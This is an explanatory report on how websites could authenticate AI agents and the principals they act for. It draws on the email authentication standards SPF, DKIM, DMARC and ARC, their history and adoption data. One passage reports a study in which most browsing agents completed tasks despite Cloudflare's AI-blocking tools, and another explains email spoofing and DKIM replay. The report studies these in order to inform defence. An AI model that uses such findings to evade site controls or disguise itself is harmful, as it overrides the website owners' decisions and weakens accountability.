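# Authenticating which AI agent acts for whom on an open network

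## What has to be proved when software acts for someone?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts for someone over a network. It opens web pages, fills in forms, calls other services and sometimes makes payments. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the company or person that runs it is its operator. Authentication means checking who sent a request, and authorization means deciding what the sender may do. The website or service that receives the request, called the verifier, has to do both. Both are hard on the internet because it is an open network, where two machines can connect without anyone's permission and without having dealt with each other before.

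A single purchase shows the difficulty. Ana asks an agent run by agentco.example to buy her a flight for at most $400 from airline.example. The agent hands the fare search to a second operator's agent, at faresearch.example, which queries the airline and reports back. The first agent then goes to the airline to buy. All the airline sees is a series of requests from computers it does not know, and it has four things to find out:

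- Which operator sent the request? For the search it was faresearch.example, for the purchase agentco.example.
- For whom? Ana, both times, though she has never heard of faresearch.example.
- With what permission? The buying agent may spend up to $400 on one ticket. The search agent may look at fares and buy nothing.
- Who answers for the result if the ticket is wrong?

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, gives a similar list and adds that a service needs a way to stop the agent and put things right.

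### Why one answer does not supply the rest

Even if the airline can prove that the purchase request came from agentco.example, it doesn't know which of that operator's customers is asking, and there may be a million of them. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the draft internet standard for signing an agent's web requests, Meunier and Major (2026) acknowledge that a valid signature shows only that the signer held a key published at a particular web address. It does not establish which company operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request.

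Or suppose the airline knows that the customer is Ana because the agent logged in with her password. The login doesn't include her $400 limit, so the airline can't tell that a $650 booking exceeds it. The airline also can't tell whether Ana or a program made the booking. A login proves control of an account, but *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that automated programs can use valid credentials too. In NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency describe sharing passwords with agents as a common way of giving them access, and one that leaves gaps in accountability.

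A service can also establish that an agent has authority for an action without necessarily knowing who granted it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). For example, a prepaid voucher for one ticket up to $400 would show what its holder may buy without identifying Ana. But faresearch.example could copy the voucher and spend it.

Both the user and the service can give or refuse an agent permission. Ana can authorize agentco.example to shop for her, but that does not oblige the airline to serve it. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this in court. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an agent that shops inside a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a district court found that Amazon had not authorized the access, whatever its customers had allowed, and barred the agent. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals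 court, lifted the ban for a different reason. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking statute.

That ruling leaves much of the question of responsibility open. It was preliminary and did not settle contract and tort claims. The judges noted that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose operator's servers contact the website directly. An agent running on agentco.example's own servers would fit the second description. The facts are also in dispute, since Amazon filed an amended complaint in September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, quotes the court as finding "little to no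 existing caselaw" on assigning responsibility for such agents.

Responsibility would remain unsettled even if the airline knew everything else. Say faresearch.example reports a fare of $380 but leaves out a $60 bag fee, and agentco.example completes the purchase at $440. Everyone knows who sent what, and Ana's instruction is on record. The purchase is $40 over her limit, and somebody has to decide whether agentco.example, faresearch.example or Ana pays the excess. Flanagan raises the same case, a trip that exceeds its budget, as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Identification helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but a contract or a law has to determine who pays. Loosemore makes the related point that calling Ana the "principal" does not settle that question.

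### Names, keys and tokens

Most proposals for answering these questions use the same few tools.

A domain name, such as agentco.example, is a name that one party registers and controls. Computers look up these names in a public directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). The holder of a domain publishes records there, most importantly the IP address of its server, which is the number other machines use to reach it. The records can also hold other text, so the holder can publish facts about itself where anyone can find them.

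To sign its messages, agentco.example first generates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps one of them, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. From a message *m* and its private key it computes a digital signature:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Anyone can then run the check

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*)

which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. If somebody changes $400 to $4,000 on the way, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) builds its whole scheme for agent identity on that property.

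A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256), and it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same document. The hash of a public key can also serve as a short name for that key. Meunier and Major use it this way, so that a signed request can identify the right key without including all of it.

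A signature by itself ties a message only to a key, and anyone can generate a key and label it "AgentCo". An airline that receives a signed request therefore has to get the key from a source linked to AgentCo, such as a page under agentco.example. The airline then knows that whoever controls that domain vouches for the key. But a swindler can register agentc0.example, with a zero, publish a key there and sign valid requests. A signature also doesn't prevent replay, in which someone copies a valid signed message and sends it again. Signers limit the damage by including an expiry time and the intended recipient's name in the signed message.

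A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, without any such calculation. The cookie that keeps Ana logged in at the airline is a bearer token, and so are most of the API keys that programs use to call online services. Bearer tokens are convenient, but NIST notes that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, and any person or program that finds one can use it. A signer, by contrast, never has to send its private key to anyone.

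People often confuse identity, reputation and authority. Identity is a name that lets the airline recognise the same party next time. Reputation is the record that the airline, or others, attach to that name. Authority is the permission a principal has granted, and it doesn't depend on reputation. Ana could give permission to an operator that opened yesterday, and agentco.example could have a spotless reputation without her permission. Reputation does depend on identity, because a record has to be attached to a name. But Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an operator from abandoning one web address and setting up another. Operators can therefore easily escape a bad record, so a stable name is mostly useful to those with a good record to protect.

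### What websites go by now

Websites currently recognise programs by their IP address, their User-Agent header and reverse DNS, which looks up the name registered for an address. *Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes all three methods as deficient.

The User-Agent header is a line of text in which a browser or program names itself. The sender writes it, so faresearch.example or a thief can enter "AgentCo" as easily as agentco.example can. Honest senders may also be vague. Meunier and Major observe that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), which compared nine coding tools, found that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot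 sends Chromium-style headers because its software is built on Chromium, though no full browser is visiting the page. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check, six used Chrome-like strings from home or local IP addresses, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

IP addresses are harder to fake, but it is often unclear whom they stand for. Most operators rent computers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and publishes them as its own. The operator then publishes the same addresses in its own list, but little connects that list to the business using the machines. Buying a dedicated block is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad history from its last owner. Nottingham (2026) notes in *Use Cases for Authentication of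 Web Bots* that a site that blocks an address also blocks everyone else who uses it, indefinitely and without explanation. If agentco.example moves to a cheaper cloud provider, it loses whatever standing its old addresses had earned, which favours companies large enough to own their infrastructure.

None of these signals can distinguish Ana from an agent that works inside her own browser, because the agent sends her cookies from her home IP address with her browser's ordinary header. The Ninth Circuit describes Perplexity's Assistant as working in roughly this way: it takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

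Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, measured how well such agents blend in with human visitors. They had seven browsing agents, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website, with 1,000 trials per agent. When they turned on the free AI-blocking tools from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it was probably caught because it had identified itself, which gives operators a reason not to identify their agents.

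The agents did behave differently from people. Their pointers jumped straight to each target, and they pasted text or typed it far faster than people do. A classifier trained on such behaviour distinguished the agents from one another and from 56 student volunteers almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no errors. But when Wang and colleagues trained it on shopping and forum visits and then tested it on flight booking, the score fell to 0.63. Adding technical details of the browser raised it to 0.97. The researchers expect an arms race as agents learn to move more like people. Even with a perfect detector, the airline would learn only which agent was using its site, such as Comet, and nothing about Ana's instructions.

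Amazon has responded to uncertainty by refusing access. It began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20, 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's complaints is that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

### The program and the running copy

The name agentco.example is also ambiguous because the operator may be running ten thousand copies of the same program at once, each for a different customer. A running copy is called an instance, and the one working for Ana this afternoon may exist for only ten minutes.

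The difference matters when something goes wrong. If a hostile web page hijacks Ana's instance, the airline will want to stop that one and keep serving the other 9,999, and an investigator will want to know which one misbehaved. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives incident investigation and liability as reasons for telling instances apart. Subagents make this harder, because Ana's instance may start several helpers of its own. Flanagan reports from the IETF's November 2026 meeting that engineers are still working out how to separate the two senses in OAuth, the widely used standard by which a user lets one service act in another without sharing a password. It is also unclear how long an instance's name should last. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks industry whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task.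 A lasting label makes investigation easier but also helps websites track Ana.

An agent's behaviour cannot replace a label. The same prompt may produce different actions on successive runs, and *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that what an agent does doesn't show which agent it is. The near-perfect classifier does not contradict this. Typing speed and pointer jumps come largely from automation code that every copy of a product shares, so they can reveal the product but not which copy Ana started.

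### Why a company login does not carry over

Most of this is manageable inside a single company. The company issues every account and every machine's credentials, keeps one list of who may do what, and can cancel an entry the same day. The same administrator controls both ends of any connection, an arrangement that engineers call a trust domain. OAuth works well for agents within one trust domain but may fall short across several, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards.

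Ana's purchase involves three domains, agentco.example, faresearch.example and airline.example, which nobody administers together, and the airline has no say in how the other two operators name their agents. NIST separates company systems, where usable tools exist, from services open to consumers, which have little or no control over the identity of the agents that connect to them. Operators and sites could make private arrangements pair by pair, but a thousand operators and a million websites would need a billion of them. Letting any agent register itself on the spot avoids this work, but registration then loses most of its value. South describes how the Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting AI models to outside tools, allowed this and ended up with large numbers of anonymous clients. Meunier and Major accordingly make it a design constraint that the two sides need no earlier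 relationship.

Email and the web have worked under that constraint for decades. A mail server accepts messages from unfamiliar servers, and for roughly the first twenty years of internet email anyone could type any sender address, much as anyone can set the User-Agent header today. A browser has to check, even on a first visit, whether the machine answering as airline.example belongs to the holder of that name. In both cases engineers chose the domain name as the thing to prove, then had to persuade millions of independent server owners to install the proof while criminals looked for ways around it. No other systems have dealt with strangers on this scale for so long, so email and the web are the closest precedents for agents. They fit the question of which operator is calling much better than the other questions, because neither was designed to show that a domain was acting for Ana, within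 a $400 limit, with part of the job passed to somebody else.

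## How does an email receiver check which domain sent a message?

Mail servers send each other messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sending server opens a connection, names itself, gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, and transmits the message. SMTP itself does not check the server's name or the sender's address. Any machine can put any domain name in them, which helps spammers and anyone who wants to pose as a bank (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*).

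Each message also has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope address during the SMTP exchange, and other servers return undeliverable mail to it. Readers rarely see this address because their mail programs show the From line, which is part of the message itself, like the letterhead on a paper letter. The two addresses can differ for legitimate reasons. For example, a shop that hires a company to send its newsletter wants its own name in the From line, while the hired company wants to receive the undeliverable copies so that it can remove dead addresses.

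Engineers added three checks on top of SMTP. SPF tests the envelope address, DKIM adds a digital signature, and DMARC compares the results with the From line. For all three, the domain's owner publishes text records in the DNS, and the receiving server looks them up.

### SPF: a list of permitted servers

To use SPF, the owner of shop.example publishes one line under that name, such as:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:mailhost.example -all`

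This permits the server at 192.0.2.10, plus any server that passes mailhost.example's own SPF check. The final term, `-all`, marks every other address as a failure.

When a message arrives, the receiver notes the IP address of the connecting server and the domain in the envelope address. It fetches that domain's SPF record and compares the IP address with each entry from left to right, stopping at the first match. The sign in front of the matching entry determines the result. A plus sign or no sign means pass, a minus sign means fail, a tilde means "probably not authorized", and a question mark means the owner takes no position. A record may trigger at most ten further lookups, including those in the records it refers to, so a company that uses many outside mail services can exceed the limit.

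A pass shows that the domain's owner permits the sending server to use the domain on the envelope. The receiver can then judge the sender by the domain's history. Kitterman expects this to be more accurate than judging by IP address, because organisations keep their domains longer than their IP addresses.

But SPF does not check the From line. A scammer can register swindle.example, publish an SPF record for their own server, and send a message with swindle.example on the envelope and shop.example in the From line. The message passes SPF, and the reader sees shop.example as the sender.

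### DKIM: a signature attached to the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) doesn't depend on which server delivers the message. The domain's owner generates a key pair and publishes the public key in the DNS under a name such as `s1._domainkey.shop.example`. The label `s1` is a selector, which lets one domain have several keys at once.

The signing server hashes the body of the message, then signs that hash together with a chosen set of header lines, such as From and Subject:

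*bh* = Hash(body)

*b* = Sign(private key, chosen header lines + DKIM line containing *bh*)

The signer adds both values to the message in a DKIM line, which also names the signing domain (`d=`), the selector (`s=`) and the header lines the signature covers. The receiver uses the domain and selector to find the public key, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Some mail servers adjust spacing or rewrap lines, which would make the check fail, so signers can choose a "relaxed" setting that ignores such changes.

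*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) emphasises that no outside authority has to issue or vouch for the keys. The receiver gets the key from the signer's own domain. This makes DKIM easy to adopt, but only as secure as the DNS. Anyone who can change shop.example's DNS records can add a key and sign as the shop.

A valid DKIM signature shows that the signing domain accepts some responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts. Crocker and colleagues deliberately separated the signer from the author, so the owner of swindle.example can validly sign a message whose From line names shop.example. The receiver also can't tell from DKIM alone what a missing signature means, since shop.example may never have signed its mail.

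### DMARC: comparing the results with the From line

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) starts from the domain that the reader sees. Herr and Levine (2026) set out the current rules in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. The owner of shop.example publishes a record at `_dmarc.shop.example`:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@shop.example`

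If a DMARC record applies to the domain in the From line, the message passes when at least one of these is true:

- SPF passes for the envelope domain, and that domain is aligned with the From domain.
- A DKIM signature verifies, and its signing domain is aligned with the From domain.

If neither is true, the message fails. If no DMARC record applies, the receiver doesn't run the test.

The owner can choose strict or relaxed alignment. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, the default, only requires them to share an organizational domain, which is usually the name the organisation registered. For example, mail.shop.example and news.shop.example are aligned under the relaxed rule but not the strict one. Neither is aligned with swindle.example under either rule.

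The `p=` part of the record states how the owner regards mail that fails:

- `none`: the owner expresses no preference.
- `quarantine`: the owner considers the message suspicious. Receivers commonly put such mail in the spam folder.
- `reject`: the owner considers the failure a clear sign that the use of its domain is not valid.

These are requests, and the receiver makes the final decision. Herr and Levine forbid receivers from rejecting a message solely because the policy is `reject`, since legitimate mail can also fail the check, for example after forwarding. A receiver with no other evidence should treat the message as if the policy were `quarantine`.

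With the `rua=` part, the owner asks receivers for regular summaries, ideally daily, of the mail they have seen under its domain and whether it passed. Owners need these because they often don't know everyone who sends mail for them. A forgotten server may still send invoices, or one department may have hired a mailing company without telling the others. Herr and Levine advise owners to begin with `p=none`, use the reports to find and fix legitimate mail that fails, and only then consider a stricter policy. They warn that this may take many months.

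DMARC protects only the exact domain name, so mail from a lookalike such as sh0p.example can still pass every check. A scammer can also put the display name "Shop Customer Service" in front of an unrelated address, and many readers will look only at the name. A pass doesn't mean that the message is safe or wanted, and a receiver may still discard it.

### One newsletter through all three checks

Suppose shop.example hires mailer.example to send its newsletter. The From line reads offers@shop.example. The envelope address is bounces@mailer.example, and the message comes from mailer.example's server at 192.0.2.25. The DNS contains these records:

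```
mailer.example                  v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.25 -all
news1._domainkey.shop.example   (public key; mailer.example has the private key)
_dmarc.shop.example             v=DMARC1; p=reject
```

The receiver first runs SPF on the envelope domain, mailer.example. That domain's record lists 192.0.2.25, so SPF passes, but for the wrong domain. The DKIM line gives shop.example as the signing domain and `news1` as the selector. The receiver fetches the public key for that selector from shop.example's DNS records, and the signature verifies.

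| Check | Domain tested | Result | Aligned with shop.example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | mailer.example | Pass | No |
| DKIM | shop.example | Pass | Yes |
| DMARC | shop.example | Pass, because of DKIM | – |

The receiver does not check the shop's own SPF record, because the envelope names a different domain. Adding mailer.example's servers to the shop's record would not have changed this.

Suppose mailer.example had signed the newsletter only with its own domain. SPF and DKIM would both pass, but neither would be aligned, so DMARC would fail. A forgery from swindle.example would produce the same results, so the receiver could not tell the hired company from the swindler. Herr and Levine acknowledge that domain owners still have no generally accepted way to publish a list of other domains that may send or sign for them.

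### How one company lets another send for it

Since shop.example can't publish a statement that mailer.example works for it, it has to let mailer.example send mail that passes as its own. In the newsletter example, it does this by publishing a public key whose private half mailer.example holds. Crocker and colleagues designed selectors partly for this purpose and mention an advertising provider as a possible partner. If the shop gives each provider a separate key, it can stop one provider from signing as shop.example by deleting one DNS record, without affecting its other mail.

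The shop could instead rely on SPF by having mailer.example use an envelope address at bounces.shop.example and publishing an SPF record there that permits mailer.example's servers. But those servers probably send mail for thousands of other customers, and one of them could put the shop's domain in both sender addresses and pass SPF and DMARC, unless mailer.example prevents it. Kitterman leaves it to the mail company to stop customers from impersonating one another. Herr and Levine add that many domain owners have published SPF records covering far too many IP addresses, and suggest putting a question mark before any permissive entry so that it can't produce a DMARC pass.

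Giving a provider its own signing key is the closest thing email has to delegation. The permission is public and the shop can revoke it, but it is hard to narrow. Crocker and colleagues envisaged a partner that signs for one specific address for a limited time, but DMARC ignores everything before the @ sign. A company with a key for shop.example can therefore send as ceo@shop.example as easily as offers@shop.example.

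The shop might try to limit the damage by giving mailer.example a key only for the subdomain news.shop.example. But under relaxed alignment, a signature from the subdomain also counts for the parent domain, so mailer.example could still send mail as the chief executive. Strict alignment prevents this, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient.

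The receiver also can't see that shop.example has delegated the signing. The signature would look the same if shop.example had signed the newsletter on its own server, or if mailer.example had passed the private key to a subcontractor. And the key doesn't limit what the newsletter may offer or how many people may receive it. An agent's principal would want limits like these, such as Ana's $400 cap.

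These checks also don't identify a person. An SPF record authorizes servers, so everyone who sends through the same server gets the same result. A DKIM key belongs to a domain. If Ben in accounts sends a message as his manager, both checks can pass, and only the company's own mail server could stop him. DKIM has an optional field for the "agent or user" on whose behalf the domain signs, but the signing domain chooses what to write as the user's name, and the name has no standard meaning for the receiver.

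DMARC's developers considered having individual users sign their messages. A standard for this, S/MIME, already existed, and some governments use it widely. The developers decided against it, partly because they wanted domains to take responsibility for mail, and partly because distributing keys takes work. Herr and Levine say this work alone is often enough to prevent adoption. A domain owner can instead publish a few records that cover all its staff.

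### From a failed working group to a 2026 standard

Several engineers proposed lists of permitted mail servers in the early 2000s, and SPF's developers began work in 2003. In 2004 an IETF working group called MARID (MTA Authorization Records in DNS) tried to agree on a single standard. Its main candidate was Sender ID, which Microsoft sponsored. SPF does not check the sender address that the reader sees, and Sender ID was an early attempt to deal with this. It included a Microsoft method for finding the address in a message's headers that was apparently responsible for the message.

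Microsoft had applied for patents covering parts of Sender ID. On August 24, the IETF received the company's offer of a licence with no fees or royalties (*History for IPR disclosure*, 2004). The offer did not satisfy open-source developers, who need to let others copy and pass on their software. Wagner (2004) reported in *Sender ID Still Making Tracks* that critics objected to clauses on sub-licensing and transfer. In an open letter on September 2, the Apache Software Foundation (2004) said that its projects, which include the spam filter SpamAssassin, could not deploy Sender ID. According to *MARID Dumps Microsoft*, by Seltzer (2004), most participants came to oppose the parts Microsoft had contributed.

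The IETF closed the group on September 22, 2004, partly because of patents. Tech Monitor reported that Ted Hardie, an IETF director responsible for the group, also described fundamental disagreements from the start over what the DNS record should contain and how receivers should check it. In the closing message, Hardie (2004) concluded that the participants' energy "would be better spent on gathering deployment experience."

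In April 2006 the IETF published two competing designs, SPF (Wong and Schlitt, 2006) and Sender ID. It labelled both experimental and noted the lack of general technical consensus. Allman, Callas and colleagues, who worked at companies including Yahoo and Sendmail, published the first edition of *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* in May 2007 as a proposed standard, which put DKIM on the standards track. SPF followed in 2014.

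An informal industry consortium developed DMARC. Its members included large mailbox providers, such as Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL, and companies such as PayPal and Bank of America. They published it in March 2015 as an informational document, outside the IETF's own working groups. The consortium considered checking the Sender header, a separate field that can name whoever transmitted a message for its author. It decided against this because readers may never see that field, so a forger could put a domain there that passes the check and still show a false From line.

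In May 2026 an IETF working group replaced the 2015 document with Herr and Levine's version, known as RFC 9989. It is a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. The basic test is unchanged, but there are several revisions:

- **Finding the organizational domain.** A receiver has to know that shop.co.uk and bank.co.uk have different owners although both end in co.uk. Receivers used to consult a separate list of such endings, but the 2015 document did not specify which list to use or how often to update it. Under the new method, a receiver handling mail from news.shop.co.uk looks for DMARC records there, then at shop.co.uk, co.uk and uk. It normally takes the shortest name that has a record, and a new tag lets registries and large organisations mark the boundary explicitly. A limit of eight queries stops attackers from wasting a receiver's time with very long names.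 Old and new software may disagree about some domains.
- **Testing a policy.** Owners could previously ask receivers to apply a policy to, say, 20% of failing messages. Receivers applied most percentages inaccurately, so a simple on-or-off testing flag replaces them.
- **Invented subdomains.** Owners can set a separate policy for mail that claims to come from a subdomain that does not exist.
- **Use of `reject`.** Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish this policy, because it can disrupt the lists.

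The working group also debated whether to stop counting SPF towards a DMARC pass. It could not reach consensus, so SPF remains.

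## How far did email authentication spread, and where does it fail?

Each domain's owner decides whether to publish SPF, DKIM and DMARC records. Researchers can measure adoption by looking up these records in the public DNS for many domains, but DKIM is hard to count this way because a scanner would have to guess each domain's selectors. A count of domains also gives a busy bank's domain the same weight as one that sends no mail.

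### How many domains publish the records

Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* analyses daily DNS snapshots that OpenINTEL, a Dutch measurement project, collects for the million most popular domains. In July 2026, 458,467 of these domains published a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those, about 215,000 domains or just over a fifth of the list, enforced it by asking receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails the DMARC check. The enforcing share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in the previous thirty days.

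The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was:

`v=DMARC1; p=none;`

Another 32,682 domains had the same record without the final semicolon. Together, the two versions make up a fifth of all DMARC records. The domains' owners ask receivers to do nothing about failing mail and give no address for reports, so they don't find out about forgeries or their own failing mail.

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, in *From Matrix to Metrics*, followed 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, whereas earlier surveys had found adoption below 5% before 2019. The researchers, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also looked for settings that undo a strict policy. For example, an owner may ask receivers to reject forgeries of shop.example but set the policy for subdomains to `none`. A scammer can then write from an invented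 name such as support.shop.example. On April 1, 2025, the valid records broke down like this:

| What the owner asks receivers to do with failing mail | Share of valid DMARC records |
|---|---|
| Nothing, at least for some names under the domain | 51.2% |
| Act on only a percentage of it | 1.8% |
| Always treat it as at least suspicious | 20.3% |
| Always reject it | 26.7% |

The last two rows add up to 47%, almost exactly the share that Berezin found fifteen months later on a longer list.

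Over the study's eight months, 89% of the domains kept the same configuration. In April, 19,625 domains were at the recommended first stage, which collects reports but provides no protection. Only about 11% of them had moved to consistent quarantine or rejection by December. Some owners went from full rejection to no record at all. Mistakes such as commas in place of semicolons or a policy spelled "quarantinei" made 625 records invalid.

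SPF is older and somewhat more common, but many SPF records authorize far too many IP addresses. In *Lazy Gatekeepers*, Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025) examined 12.8 million domains in early 2023 and found SPF records on 56.5% of them. Among the top million domains, the share was 60.2%, compared with about 37% in a 2014 study of a similar list. Of the domains examined, 34.7% allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail. A single `include` of a big hosting company's record can allow that many, which exposes the domain to forgery by the host's other customers. The researchers emailed 111,951 operators about problems in their records, and two weeks later the operators had corrected 3.3% of the faulty entries.

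### What the large mailbox providers changed

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to their users. Starting in 2024, these senders had to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record. Microsoft followed in May 2025. According to Länge and colleagues, all three accept `p=none`, although Microsoft recommends `reject`. All three recommend, but do not require, asking for reports. Mail from senders who ignore the rules may go to the spam folder or bounce. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that bulk senders must avoid unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe, and that Gmail began enforcing its rules more strictly in November 2025.

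The year before Google announced its bulk-sender rules, it introduced a weaker rule that required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. Unauthenticated messages had since fallen by 75%, according to the announcement, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google reported another fall of 65% after the 2024 rules took effect, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells DMARC services.

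These numbers show that senders complied or stopped sending. Fraud may have fallen much less, because scammers can authenticate mail from their own domains.

Berezin's data show that the number of DMARC records jumped after the 2024 rules, but enforcement saw no lasting rise. Google and Yahoo had asked for a record, and many domain owners published the shortest one that met the requirement. A stricter policy offers most owners little reward for the risk, because the people deceived by forgeries are often customers or strangers. Herr and Levine warn that finding every legitimate sender can take months, and an owner who tightens the policy too early may send the company's own invoices to the spam folder.

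Small operators may also lack the time to process the reports. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family, commented under Berezin's article that this was too much work for a hobby, and that `quarantine` might make existing delivery problems worse.

Still, the mandates spread email authentication further in months than the standards alone had in years. The IETF can publish a standard, but it can't make anyone adopt it. A shop whose receipts must reach Gmail users has to follow Google's rules.

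### Forwarding and mailing lists

Suppose Ben writes from ben@shop.example to Ana's old university address, and the university forwards the message to her current mailbox. The message reaches her mail provider from the university's server, which is not in the shop's SPF record, so SPF fails. If the university puts its own domain on the envelope, SPF passes, but for a domain that doesn't match the one in Ben's From line. The shop can't solve this by listing the university's servers, because it doesn't know which of its correspondents forward their mail. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, consider it infeasible for senders to cover every possible forwarder.

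DKIM can survive forwarding if the university changes nothing that the signature covers, but mailing lists usually change something. If Ben writes to a chess club's list, the list's server may put "[Chess]" in the subject line and add a footer with an unsubscribe link. Ben's signature no longer matches the message, so DKIM fails. SPF can't help either, so Ben's genuine message fails DMARC as a forgery would.

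This did limited damage while strict policies were mostly for businesses that send statements and receipts. Then in 2014 Yahoo and AOL, which provided personal addresses for millions of people, adopted strict policies after spammers obtained users' address books and began writing to the contacts in the users' names. CircleID (2015) describes the side effect as "screwing up nearly every discussion list on the planet." When a Yahoo user posted to a list, other members' mail providers rejected the copies. Some list software treats repeated rejections as a sign of a dead address, so members could lose their subscriptions because of someone else's post.

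Yahoo and AOL had a real problem to solve, but much of the burden of their solution fell on list operators and users of other mail services, who had no say in it. Many lists now replace the author's address in the From line with their own. DMARC then passes, but it checks the list's domain instead of Ben's.

### Unwanted mail that passes

Spammers can exploit DKIM through replay. A spammer opens an account at a respected mail service and sends one message to an address they control. The service signs the message, and the spammer then sends the signed copy from other servers to millions of people. The signature remains valid because it doesn't cover the envelope recipient. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) traces the problem to blind copies (Bcc), which allow a message to reach people it doesn't name, so the receiver can't tell a replayed message from a blind copy.

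SPF fails for these messages, but DMARC requires only one aligned pass, which DKIM provides. The spam therefore benefits from the mail service's good reputation. The service may have limited the account to a few hundred messages a day, but it has no control over copies sent from someone else's servers.

A spammer can also use a lookalike domain, such as sh0p.example, instead of forging the real one, and still meet all the authentication requirements in the bulk-sender rules. Email from a thief who breaks into Ben's real mailbox will also pass authentication.

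The receiver then has to judge the domain by other evidence, such as how people reacted to its earlier mail. A new domain has no history, so receivers have good reason to distrust it, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

### ARC and the trusted forwarder

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to fix the authentication failures that forwarding causes. Its developers proposed it in October 2015, and the IETF published it as an experiment in 2019. Under ARC, the chess list's server checks Ben's message on arrival and records in it that DKIM passed for shop.example. The server then makes its usual changes and signs the message. Any later server can add its own record and signature. The message now fails DMARC, but Ana's mail company can verify the ARC signatures and read that the message passed DKIM when it reached the list.

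But a spammer's server can add the same record. It can invent a message from Ben, state that DKIM passed, and sign the statement with a valid key for swindle.example. Ana's mail company can confirm that swindle.example made the statement but not that it is true. ARC also doesn't record what each server changed, so a list that added a footer would look the same as one that replaced Ben's entire message.

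The mail company therefore has to know in advance which forwarders to trust. Adams and Levine report that even early adopters of ARC never built a proper reputation system for forwarders. They kept lists of ones they trusted, which worked between partners but couldn't cover the many forwarders on the open internet. ARC was more useful inside a single organisation, where one operator controlled all the servers. According to CircleID, large mail providers already had a good idea of where the mailing lists were in 2014, and people had often suggested exempting them. Either approach puts little-known lists at a disadvantage.

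In April 2026 the IETF restarted its DMARC working group solely to reclassify ARC as Historic, a label for specifications it no longer recommends. According to the group's charter, on the page *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, ARC has had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact."

Seth Blank, a co-chair of the group, disagreed at first, writing on the IETF's DMARC mailing list in January about seeing strong adoption. Within days, in the thread *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*, Blank was more comfortable with retiring ARC before a replacement was ready.

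The reclassification was still a draft in late October 2026, so ARC's official status had not changed. The new status would not require anyone to switch ARC off. In *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)*, Azad (2026) reports searching the group's mailing list from December 2025 to April 2026 and finding no message from Google, Microsoft or Yahoo that gave a date for switching it off.

### DKIM2: signing each step

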